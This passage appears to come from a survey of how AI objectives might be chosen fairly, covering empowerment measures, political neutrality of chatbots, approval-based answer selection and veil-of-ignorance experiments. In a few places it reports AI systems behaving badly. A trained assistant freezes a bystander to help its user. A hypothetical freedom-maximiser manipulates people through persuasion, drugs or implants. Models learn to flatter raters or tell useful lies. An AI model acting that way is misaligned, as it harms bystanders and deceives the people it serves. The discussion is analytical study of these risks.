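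The discount for delay has a similar effect on ambitious plans. If $\gamma_h$ is 0.99 a month, a goal that someone is certain to attain in ten years has a $C$ of 0.30 and adds only 9% as much as one they can attain today.

Heitzig and Potham call $\gamma_h$ and five other parameters normative, and list what each one does.

| Parameter | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|
| $\gamma_h$ | Goals that take a long time count for more |
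| $\zeta$ | A few reliable options count for more than many uncertain ones |
| $\xi$ | The least powerful people get more priority |
| $\gamma_r$ | People's later power counts for more |
| $\eta$ | Steady power counts for more than power that rises and falls |
| $\rho$ | The robot avoids uncertainty more strongly |

These choices can change the robot's decisions. Suppose it can give Ann 16 goals and Ben two, or give each of them three. With $\xi = 1$ the unequal division scores higher (0.83 against 0.58), and with $\xi = 2$ the equal one does (2.17 against 1.98). The conditions in the derivation allow either value.

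The formula also has a problem when the robot can affect who exists. Adding a person with unlimited power leaves $P$ unchanged, and $P$ rises with each person's power, so adding someone with any finite amount must lower it. If Ann and Ben have two goals each, adding a third person with two goals lowers $P$ from 0 to −0.58. If Ann has four goals and Ben has one, $P$ is −0.32, but it would be 2 if Ben had never existed. Designers could keep people on the list after they die, with 0 bits, so that the robot could not raise $P$ by killing anyone, but it would still have a reason to prevent births. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large applications, as in welfare theory, but they don't propose a solution.

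The paper's conclusion mentions a compromise that would give up neutrality. The robot could start with no view about what a person wants, learn from their behaviour, and weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it. Weighting would solve the problem of the useless switches and reduce the effect of arbitrary subdivisions. But goals that the person has never shown any sign of having would then count for little, and a goal-blind objective was meant to keep those goals open.

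### People outside the objective

An assistant that widens one person's options can narrow someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 5 × 5 grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a target square, and a new target appeared whenever they succeeded. The researchers trained assistants to maximise either the user's empowerment or progress towards the user's apparent goal. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected the state of the grid three steps later, and compared this with the effect under an assistant that acted at random.

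The table shows how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than the random one did. Each row covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | **27%** | **96%** |

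Giving the assistant more abilities didn't always make things worse for the bystander. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way, which may be why the rate fell under the empowerment objective. The ability to freeze the bystander for three steps produced the largest gap between the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user, and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the assistant had less reason to intervene.

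Some of the measured harm is a failure to help. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moves the box because the user doesn't need that square. A random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident, so the method counts leaving the box in place as disempowerment. The harm is more direct in other layouts, where one assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's target and then stood on the target for the rest of the episode.

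One remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment in 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer targets.

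Maximising a plain sum can also harm the person with less power. Suppose a user can attain 16 goals and a bystander two, and the assistant can raise the user's number to 64 by taking away one of the bystander's. Total power would rise from 5 bits to 6, so the assistant would do it, but Heitzig and Potham's $P$, with $\xi = 1$, would fall from 0.83 to −0.02. They also suggest using power as a limit, so that an assistant serves its own user but may not take actions that reduce everyone's long-term aggregate power. This limit seems to suit a personal assistant better, because its user expects it to take their side. The designers must still decide who counts as affected, and the assistant must model what each of those people could do.

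### Maximising how free people feel

A simpler proposal is to ask people how free they feel instead of modelling their options. In *Freedom Is All We Need*, a LessWrong post, Leo Glisic suggests that every superintelligent AI system should share the objective of maximising people's sense of freedom. Each person would have a freedom score between 0 and 1, perhaps based on regular surveys, and the system would maximise the sum of these scores. Glisic argues that people feel free when they can act on their values, so the feeling summarises values that they could never list completely.

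This approach handles Ann's Sunday better than counting goals does. If she cares about church and not about shops, closing the church will make her feel less free, no matter how finely anyone describes the shops. But it brings back the problem of adaptation. A prisoner who has stopped wanting to leave could report a score of 0.9, while a billionaire who resents paying taxes could report 0.3. Counting attainable goals ranks the billionaire above the prisoner, and the prisoner's score on that measure doesn't rise when he lowers his expectations.

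Glisic recognises that it might be easier for an AI system to change how free people feel, through persuasion, drugs or brain implants, than to change their circumstances. The post therefore adds restrictions: the system must never lie, must not harm anyone to raise the total, and may reduce one person's freedom only if others gain several times as much. Glisic admits that it would be hard to write such rules so that an AI system couldn't exploit them. Much of the proposal's moral content is then in these rules rather than in the freedom score.

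The proposal also departs from anonymity by giving more weight to older people's scores, up to an age at which the weight levels off. This is meant to make the total reflect some "wisdom" without letting the old dominate. If a child's weight is half an adult's, the system would raise an adult's score by 0.2 rather than a child's by 0.3. Voting rules commonly give adults more influence because judgement matters in voting. Doing so is harder to defend here, because the score measures how well someone's life is going by their own standards, and a child's life matters as much as an adult's.

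One reader of the post also objected that people's freedoms conflict, since one person may want a future that another wants to prevent. Glisic replied that the system would look for ways to satisfy each of them partly, and get better at it over time. The same reader asked whether the system should put more effort into helping someone who wants a thing on Monday and resents its consequences on Tuesday, or give up and help a neighbour who is easier to satisfy. Glisic answered that it would put its effort where the return is highest, so people with unstable values would receive less until they became more consistent. This follows from maximising a sum, but it means that two people with equal weights can get very different amounts of help because one is easier to satisfy.

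The reader also doubted that people would answer the question as intended, since someone asked how free they feel may report how satisfied they are. Glisic agreed and added that words can change meaning over time, as "liberal" has. If many people reported their satisfaction instead, the freedom score would measure life satisfaction, with the same uncertainty about whether a 7 means the same thing in Tokyo and Jakarta.

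## Defining neutrality between ideologies

Every measure of welfare or access discussed so far helps some ways of life more than others, usually unintentionally. For example, counting the goals people can attain can favour shops over churches, and raising incomes can break up a village of herders. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a state can avoid favouring some ways of life, and their distinctions also apply to AI systems that answer political questions.

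### Three senses of neutrality

John Rawls separated three things that people might mean by neutrality.

- A procedure is neutral if people can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to values such as consistency and impartiality.
- A state has neutral aims if it does nothing in order to promote one view of the good life over another.
- A state has neutral effects if its policies don't make any such view more or less likely to win followers.

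A government that requires schools to teach children their legal rights may have no wish to weaken any religion, but some children who learn that they are free to leave a strict community will leave. A policy with a neutral aim can therefore have effects that favor some outlooks over others. Rawls gave up on neutral effects for this reason. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) recounts his view that institutions such as schools inevitably influence which outlooks spread, and that trying to counteract this is futile. He claimed neutral aims for his own theory, but not a neutral procedure, because the theory rests on substantive ideas about fairness.

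Neutral effects are also an unattractive goal for chatbots. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) points out that a chatbot trained with a penalty for every shift in people's voting intentions would have to hide good arguments, and might lie, to stop people from changing their minds. He describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with language models raised support for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. In his view, the shift alone doesn't prove bias, because it also matters whether the models gave people good reasons or left out important information.

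According to Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, most defenders of liberal neutrality have settled on a standard related to neutral aims. It requires the reasons for a policy to be sufficient without any support from controversial claims about what makes life valuable. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), objects that this standard permits too much. A government could make the majority's religion official merely to strengthen its own authority. It would plainly be favouring that religion, even without judging whether it is true. A company that had its chatbot praise the governing party to protect its contracts would be doing something similar.

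Patten instead proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival views equally. This standard suits AI systems because anyone can examine a chatbot's answers, while its developers' intentions and its effects on society are hard to establish.

### Raz on degrees of neutrality

The philosopher Joseph Raz defined neutrality more strictly, as helping or hindering each side to the same degree. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, quote his remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and conclude that AI developers can approximate it. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, interprets Raz as saying that a state cannot even approximate neutrality.

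The disagreement is about which baseline to use. In Raz's example, Uruguay has no dealings with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, but could sell a product that only one of them lacks. Selling the product would break Uruguay's neutrality if the baseline is its existing trade, but if the baseline is the help it could have given, withholding the product hurts the country that needs it. Raz thought there are always rival baselines and no rational way to choose between them. Calling one chatbot more neutral than another therefore makes sense only once someone has said what would count as equal help.

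### Testing the impossibility argument

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible, partly because the idea of neutrality already favors particular values, such as tolerance and civility. This is true, and a person who wants the state to enforce the one true faith has no reason to accept a neutral state. But people can be neutral for reasons that are not themselves neutral. In Patten's example, the United States stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. Its motive is partial, but it still takes neither side. A developer can likewise value tolerance openly and then treat rival views equally. This still excludes some views. Patten accepts this, and thinks a state owes no neutral treatment to views that would deny other people the freedom to live by their own views.

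Fisher and colleagues also argue that the political centre is a position like any other. Iwasa makes a related point with a numerical example. If A wants the state to supply −4 units of some good and B wants 6, supplying 1 unit is neutral because it is five units from what each wants. If a third person, C, wants 1 unit, the same policy gives C exactly what C wants, and no other amount is equally far from all three preferences. Iwasa adds that supplying 1,000 units would be nearly neutral, since the three distances would differ by only about 1%, even though nobody wants that amount.

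This is a good objection to systems that recommend a compromise between opposing positions. If a user asks about abortion and a chatbot recommends a limit of 15 weeks, it has sided against everyone who wants a different limit. The objection is weaker against a chatbot that presents the case for each position and recommends none, although it still has to choose which arguments to include.

Their third argument is that doing nothing favours the stronger side. Iwasa retells a story by the philosopher Alan Montefiore about two children who each ask their father for support in a quarrel. If he refuses to intervene, the older and stronger child wins. An AI system that declines to discuss an election similarly gives an advantage to whichever campaign has more money for advertising. Raz, however, concluded from the story that the father may be neutral and still be unfair to the weaker child, so neutrality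 isn't always the right goal. The father's refusal has unequal effects on the children even if he isn't trying to help the older one.

Neutrality also faces technical obstacles. People choose the training data and rate the answers, and their choices and ratings can introduce bias. Because language models generate text partly at random, a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a slanted answer. Developers can therefore expect errors, as with any standard they try to meet.

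The arguments rule out neutral effects and a foundation free of values, but equal treatment remains possible within a limited range of views. Fisher and colleagues concede something similar, that neutral justification may be achievable for people who accept the values behind it.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system and one to all the AI systems in use. In the table, $M(x)$ is a system's answer to question $x$, $y^*$ is the answer the user would prefer, and $k$ is a threshold. Each $y_i$ is an answer with viewpoint $i$. $b(i)$ describes the bias of an answer, and $B(i)$ describes the bias of a system. $K$ and $L$ are two sets of information about the user, such as different locations.

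| Technique | Definition | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | $M(x) = \varnothing$ | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | $\text{dist}(M(x), y^*) > k$ | The reply can confuse people or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | $M(x) = \{y_1, \dots, y_m\}$ | Answers are long, and someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | $M(x) = \{y_i, b(i)\}$ | A biased answer can still persuade people after it has a label |
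| Uniform neutrality | $M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$ | The system can't adapt to its user |
| Reflective neutrality | User $U_j$ gets system $M_j$, which shares the user's bias | People hear only their own views |
| System transparency | $M_i, B(i)$ | Users may be influenced by a bias they know about |
| Neutrality through diversity | $\text{Var}(M_1(x), \dots, M_n(x)) > k$ | Systems contradict each other, and some may spread misinformation |

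The paper's example of avoidance is a chatbot that, when asked what share of the budget should go to schools, replies with the ages of the children who attend them. Even a relevant fact can imply a view, since stating the current share may look like endorsing it. A "political nutrition label" could provide system transparency by listing a model's leanings on economic and social questions and likely sources of bias, such as its training data.

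Answers that few people would call neutral can satisfy several of the definitions. If a socialist asks about taxes and the system replies with a passionate case for abolishing them, the reply counts as avoidance because it is far from the one the user would prefer. A system that gives every user the same conservative answer satisfies uniform neutrality, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. Variance is also a poor test of diversity. On a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), a group with nine systems at −8 and one at 8 has a variance of 23. By this measure it is more diverse than a group with five systems at −4 and five at 4, which has a variance of 16.

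The techniques also conflict, since uniform neutrality requires the same answer for everyone and reflective neutrality requires answers that differ with each user's politics. Dai and Xiao would keep both kinds of measure, despite their incompatibility, because each captures part of what people mean by neutrality. That is sensible for an auditor describing a system, but the system's developers still have to decide whether a socialist and a conservative should get the same answer.

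### How models responded

Fisher and colleagues then examined which of the four answer-level techniques existing models use. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1, all released by early 2025. They asked the models about voting procedures, human rights, political opinions and conspiracy theories, and added some harmful requests. For each type of question, they chose the response they thought best.

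GPT-4o came closest to the researchers' choices. It presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of the political opinion questions and refused every harmful request. R1 took a side without saying so on about 21% of the opinion questions, and Llama did on 8%. R1 also engaged with 83% of the harmful requests, and Llama with 30%. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a summary of the work that covers ten models, reports that open-source models were more biased overall.

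GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own. When two people checked 15 answers from each dataset, the agreement rate was 75%, so modest differences between models mean little. The results also depend on which responses are treated as ideal. For questions based on the UN's declaration of human rights, the ideal was a direct answer, but Claude presented several viewpoints on 69% of them. A government that rejects part of the declaration would consider Claude's answers more neutral. The test covers none of the techniques for whole systems or for the range of systems on offer.

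### Maximum equal approval

Stray leaves the judgement of neutrality to the people who disagree. For controversial questions, he proposes a rule called maximum equal approval. Researchers show an answer to people on each side and ask whether it fairly includes their view alongside others. People can say yes to this more easily than they can say they like the answer. Among answers that each side approves at an equal rate, the AI system should give the one with the highest rate. Stray borrows from Wikipedia's policy on neutral articles, under which editors should write a text that all the main parties to a dispute accept as an accurate account of their own position.

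Suppose three answers get the following approval.

| | Side A | Side B | Gap | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 80% | 20% | 60 | 20% |
| Answer 2 | 55% | 55% | 0 | **55%** |
| Answer 3 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% |

Stray's rule selects answer 2. Answer 1 pleases one side at the other's expense, and answer 3 is equally unwelcome to everyone, which makes it the equivalent of Iwasa's 1,000 units.

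If equality comes first, however, the rule can make both sides worse off. Suppose one available answer has 40% approval from each side, and the only other has 60% from one side and 58% from the other. A strict reading of the rule selects the first because only its approval rates are equal, although both sides like it less. The formula that subtracts variance from average welfare can also make both sides worse off. Choosing the answer with the higher minimum approval avoids this problem, and here it selects the second answer, whose minimum is 58% rather than 40%.

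*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, which Stray wrote with four colleagues, deals with the problem in its formal definition. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two sides' approval scores, the chosen answer is

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the Pareto frontier, the set of answers where one side's approval can't be raised without lowering the other's. An answer with scores of 40 and 40 isn't on the frontier and can't be chosen, because an answer with scores of 60 and 58 has higher approval from both sides. If approval can vary smoothly and each side has some answer it likes more than the other side does, the frontier contains exactly one pair of equal scores. Minimising the gap and maximising the lower score then give the same result.

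When the list of possible answers is short, minimising the gap in approval between the two sides can select a different answer from maximising the lower approval figure. For example, one answer might get approval of 60 from one side and 50 from the other, while a second gets 49 and 58, so neither is better on both sides. Minimising the gap selects the second answer, with a gap of 9 rather than 10, while maximising the lower figure selects the first, with 50 rather than 49. The first answer seems better here, because the second gives up 11 points of approval on one side to gain 8 on the other, and lowers the approval of whichever side is less satisfied.

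### What people approve of

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray and colleagues tested the rule on 7,434 people in the United States and 20 disputed issues, including abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and others angry or slanted, and collected eight answers to each. Five were ordinary responses from current models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Participants stated their position on an issue, read one answer without knowing its source, and said how much they approved of it. The researchers converted these approval ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

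| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side | Share of issues where it best met the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | **60%** |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
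| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

Comparing Grok's ordinary answers with the balanced ones shows why the level of approval matters. Both had an average gap of 0.01, but Grok's answers were on the frontier for only 5% of issues, against 85% for the balanced answers. Larger gaps on individual issues also offset each other in Grok's average, because its answers leaned towards liberals on some issues, such as abortion, and towards conservatives on others, such as deportation.

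People approved of a balanced answer less than of one that argued their own side, but the average drop was below 10%. The drop was much larger on a few issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote that there is "no place for school vouchers, period".

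The result supports the practical claim that opponents can accept the same answer. It is weaker evidence of how good that answer could be, because the study compared only eight answers to each question and scores above 0.70 on both sides were rare. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), a research proposal, lists three goals for a neutral system: telling the truth, avoiding manipulation and winning trust across political divides. The study addresses only the third. It used questions about values and did not test whether the answers people approved of made their beliefs more accurate.

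### Who counts as a side

Measuring approval requires first dividing people into sides. The study did this separately for each issue, using a standard survey question such as whether abortion should be legal. This was a good decision because views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the general divide between liberals and conservatives. An assistant that balanced only those two groups would miss many of the people who disagree about unions.

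Stray would include positions that many people hold, or that matter to many people, and leave out the rest. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests that if there is room for $k$ sides in a population of $n$, any group with similar views and at least $n/k$ members should be guaranteed representation. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. A group would then need between a fifth and a third of the population to be guaranteed representation, depending on the number of groups, so a view that 15% of people hold could go unrepresented.

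The cut-off also depends on context. Stray thinks that an AI system usually needn't present the case for a flat earth, but that it should do so if the user is a flat-earther or if an important policy depends on the question. Two people can therefore ask the same question and get different answers. But Stray objects that language models give different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani about the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh, and says that all users should get the same one. He also warns that anyone who could make a fringe view look popular, for instance by planting text in a model's training data, could get it treated as a side.

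Maximum equal approval is impartial between sides rather than between persons, so it raises the same conflict as the example of two countries with 90 and 10 residents. If side A has 90 members and side B has 10, an answer approved by 80% of A and 20% of B satisfies 74 people, while an answer approved by 55% of each side satisfies 55. A rule that counted every person's approval equally would choose the first answer. Maximum equal approval instead gives each member of side B nine times as much influence as each member of side A.

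Stray and colleagues use this feature to answer the objection that treating an oppressor and the oppressed equally preserves the oppression. They reply that the less powerful side is often the smaller one, whose members get extra influence under their rule. They add that people often disagree about which side has more power, and that an AI system that favours one side will lose the other side's trust. The first reply fails where a small elite dominates a large majority, because the rule then gives the elite the extra influence. The argument about trust still applies, but some people would rather have an AI system that supports the majority's cause than one the elite also trusts.

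### A floor that preferences can't move

Even Stray and colleagues would exclude some popular positions, such as incitement to immediate violence. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would start with such limits, and argue that AI systems should meet fixed minimum standards whatever people prefer. A system should solve the user's problem as competently as possible, but only by accurate, honest and lawful means. If no helpful answer meets all three conditions, it should refuse.

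Kazeev and Phan's main evidence is that people often reward the wrong thing. Users say they want honest assistants, yet they rate answers higher when the answers agree with them, so models trained on their ratings learn to flatter. Local customs can be a problem too. In a survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe is never justifiable. An assistant that adapted to such views might help people arrange bribes and entrench a system that many of them would like to escape. Kazeev and Phan stress that rich countries have the same problem, citing a finding that 68% of Europeans think bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

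Differences are welcome above the floor of minimum standards. An assistant can follow local customs in matters such as language and holidays. It can also adapt its advice on questions where neither side is simply correct, such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation, but it should present the range of reasonable views on them. It may not treat a value that violates the floor as another legitimate option.

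Honesty is a limit in this scheme because a system optimized only for results would learn to tell useful lies. It might, for example, overstate a treatment's benefits to persuade patients to keep taking it. The limit isn't absolute in practice. Kazeev and Phan accept that users will abandon an assistant that lectures them about sales pitches, so they allow it to write a persuasive pitch but not to invent a customer's testimonial. They also allow some omissions that the law requires, such as those under Europe's "right to be forgotten", as long as the system discloses them as far as it can.

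One objection is that this floor is itself cultural, a set of Western Enlightenment values presented as universal. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence of it comes from a particular tradition, but they reply that developers can check each standard against something other than popularity: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against the model's own estimates of what is true, and lawfulness against whether officials apply rules predictably and to everyone. Views about gender roles have no such external test, so anyone assessing them can only add up what people think.

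The reply works well for accuracy, because a forecast of rain is right or wrong in every culture. It works less well for the cases that Kazeev and Phan find most troubling, which include caste segregation and the punishment of same-sex relationships. A system could describe the arguments for caste segregation accurately and honestly, and a state could enforce the segregation through predictable rules. If questions about gender roles have no external test, many of them also seem to belong among the legitimate differences an assistant should adapt to. The floor would need a further principle, such as equal standing for all persons, to exclude these practices. That principle is easy to defend, but it is a moral commitment that no external benchmark can establish.

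The floor can still correct a weakness in maximum equal approval. Stray and colleagues hope that accurate answers will win more approval, because each side will object to the other's misleading claims. But neither side will object to a mistake they share. People in rich countries, for instance, tend to overestimate how many people live in extreme poverty, so an answer that repeated the error could win approval from both sides of a debate about foreign aid. Designers could apply the floor first and then use approval to choose among the remaining answers.

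### A view from everywhere

Neither proposal assumes that a language model starts out impartial. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) suggests that it might, in a limited way. Rawls proposed choosing principles without knowing one's place in society, which is hard because people can't forget their own lives. A language model has no class or religion to forget, and it has learned from the writing of people of many classes and religions. Neuman calls its possible standpoint a "view from everywhere", in contrast to the view from nowhere that philosophers have sought by setting identity aside.

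He presents this as a hypothesis and gives three less flattering explanations for answers that sound impartial. A model may be averaging the opinions in its training data. It may be repeating the outlook of the educated, English-speaking professionals who wrote much of that data. Or its developers may have rewarded it for talking about fairness and inclusion.

Neuman proposes tests to tell these apart, some of which use invented groups. Suppose a policy would give two units to each of 900 Orins and take ten from each of 100 Taves, who are already worse off. The policy would raise the total by 800 units, but a model that gives priority to the worst off should reject it. If the model's decision changes when researchers rename the groups after real ones and keep the numbers the same, it is responding to the names. Researchers could also run each test before and after fine-tuning to see whether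 the impartial language comes from the training text or from later instruction.

In the approval study, four of the five ordinary models won more approval from liberals than from conservatives, which gives some reason to doubt that their answers represent everybody's views. The fifth, Grok, leaned in different directions on different issues. The study doesn't show whether the lean comes from the training text or from later instruction, and approval of political answers is only an indirect test of reasoning about justice.

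Developers could add writing from neglected groups to the training data, but they would have to decide how much weight to give each group. Neuman asks whether the weight should depend on population, vulnerability or past exclusion, and whether hateful and authoritarian views should count as much as others. He concludes that there is no neutral answer. He would use language models to compare perspectives and reveal hidden assumptions. Decisions would be left to accountable institutions in which the people affected can correct a model's descriptions of them.

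## Choosing the objective by a fair procedure

Neuman's problem of how much weight to give each group arises in every part of an objective, because every measure and formula favours someone. A designer who doubts that any objective is neutral can still look for a fair way to choose one. For example, two children who disagree about what an equal slice of cake looks like can agree that one cuts and the other picks. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed such procedures for choosing an AI system's objective, some hypothetical and some involving real votes.

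### Principles that people accept for different reasons

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that designers shouldn't look for the true moral theory and build it into machines. He thinks it very unlikely that any existing theory is entirely right. Following Rawls, he also holds that even if someone found the true theory, reasonable people would still disagree, because evidence and reasoning alone would not persuade them all. An AI system built on that theory would impose it on everyone who rejected it, and if the system were powerful, this could amount to domination.

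Gabriel instead looks for principles that people could accept for AI in particular while keeping their other beliefs. Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus. For example, one person may support a ban on torture because they believe human life is sacred, and another because the ban reduces suffering. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

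The rights with the widest support mostly forbid harming people, so they leave many decisions open. An AI system that must choose between funding a clinic and funding a school violates none of these rights either way. Rights to health care and education would give it more guidance, but they have less support around the world.

Agreement on wording can also hide disagreement. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on what these principles mean and whom they apply to. More of the documents came from companies than from any other source, and people in Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in writing them.

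### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

*A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which Gabriel wrote with Geoff Keeling, criticises two common proposals for what AI systems should aim for. One is to follow human intentions, and the other is to be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling think both give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties. If a user tells an assistant to reserve every free appointment at a clinic so that they can pick one later, doing so would follow the user's intentions, but other patients also have a claim to those appointments.

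Gabriel and Keeling also object that neither answer gives enough weight to the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects. In the summary of a talk at the University of Oxford, Gabriel proposes that AI systems should align with whatever principles a fair process produces. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says these principles set out what each party can properly claim. It adds that they should come from fair public deliberation and have people's active support, and that they may vary with local customs and the system's job.

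A fair process must also handle claims of unequal strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of an AI-Humanity talk, uses the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose Ann and Ben both need the last hospital bed, and Ann's claim is one and a half times as strong as Ben's. A system that always meets the stronger claim gives Ann the bed, while a proportional system holds a lottery in which Ann has a 60% chance and Ben 40%. If every hospital always meets the stronger claim, patients in Ben's position never get the bed. With the lottery, they get it 40% of the time, but each time a patient with a stronger claim goes without.

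Lotteries treat people alike before the draw but not after it. Manski notes that Americans already accept this for jury service, tax audits and Green Cards. Everyone has the same chance in those cases. If the chances are unequal, someone must decide how strong each person's claim is, which requires the kind of interpersonal comparison that a fair procedure was supposed to avoid.

### Choosing a society without knowing one's place in it

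Harsanyi and Rawls both tried to derive principles of justice by imagining someone who has to choose a society without knowing which of its members they will be. Suppose the choice is between two societies of ten people, and the numbers show each person's utility.

| | Nine people | Tenth person | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 10 each | 1 | **9.1** | 1 |
| Society B | 7 each | 7 | 7 | **7** |

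Harsanyi's impartial observer assumes an equal chance of being each of the ten people and maximises expected utility. Expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 in society A and 7 in society B, so the observer chooses A. With equal chances, expected utility always equals average utility. The equal chances also give each person's utility equal weight, whereas Harsanyi's theorem about lotteries does not specify the weights.

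Rawls called his version the original position. The people choosing are behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their social position and moral beliefs. According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, it also hides their abilities, education and psychological dispositions. Rawls added that they have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in any position, so they can't calculate an expected utility. He argued that they would instead compare the worst positions and choose B.

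Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about whether ignorance justifies equal probabilities. If the chance of being the tenth person is $p$, the expected utility of society A is $10 - 9p$, which falls below 7 when $p$ is more than one third. Harsanyi's observer sets $p$ at one tenth, while Rawls's parties have no reason to choose any particular value. Harsanyi replied that people who always prepared for the worst could never cross a street. Rawls defended such caution only for the choice of a society's basic principles, which people make once and then have to live with.

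Utilities derived from choices between lotteries already reflect dislike of risk, so the observer can't count it again. If the numbers in the table were incomes instead, a cautious observer could choose B and still assume equal chances. With an inequality aversion of 2, society A is worth the same as a guaranteed income of 5.3, which is less than B's 7. Followers of Harsanyi and Rawls can therefore agree on how to divide money while disagreeing about how to reason behind the veil.

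It is also unclear which AI systems Rawls's principles would cover. He meant them for the basic structure of society, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports that some philosophers include only institutions with legal force in that structure, which leaves out private companies. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that runs public services. He thinks they would probably want safety and some human control in every case, and might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the people who have least. If that requirement applied globally, no AI system would count as aligned unless it benefited the world's poorest people.

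### What people chose behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested how people make such a choice. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three computer players. The researchers randomly assigned positions in the group, which ranged from severely disadvantaged to very productive.

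Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the group. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping players who were already doing well. Some participants chose before they knew their position, and the rest chose afterwards.

In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely than people who knew their position to choose the assistant that helped the worst-off. Their odds of choosing it were 9.3 times as high in the first study and between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high in the next three. The odds were 2.6 times as high in the second study, so if half the people who knew their position had chosen that assistant, 72% of those behind the veil would have chosen it.

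The researchers then gave participants new positions and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among people who had first chosen to help the worst-off and would now gain by switching, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. Among people who had first chosen the largest harvest and would now gain by switching, the figures were 29% and 33%, respectively.

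Participants also gave reasons for their choices. In the first study, whether people behind the veil mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in what they chose, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political views for less than 3%. People may have come up with their reasons after choosing, so the 51% doesn't prove that thinking about fairness caused the choice.

The results fit neither philosopher's argument well. Participants had a one in four chance of each position, as Harsanyi assumes. Choosing the largest total harvest would have given them more trees on average, but the veil made them more likely to help the worst-off. Rawls predicted that choice, but his parties make it to protect themselves, not because they care about fairness. The studies provide better evidence that a veil makes people think about fairness than they do for either theory as a description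 of how people reason.

The wording of the two principles may also have affected participants' choices. When Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" in the fifth study, the veil no longer had a significant effect. With 235 participants, that study could have missed a modest effect, although the fourth study detected one with 253 participants.

Participants in the harvesting game had only two options. They could not choose a mixed principle that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total, which Frohlich and colleagues had found support for in earlier experiments. According to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the DeepMind researchers wanted the experiment repeated with other uses of AI and in more cultures, since earlier studies of the veil came from India, Sweden and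 the United States.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

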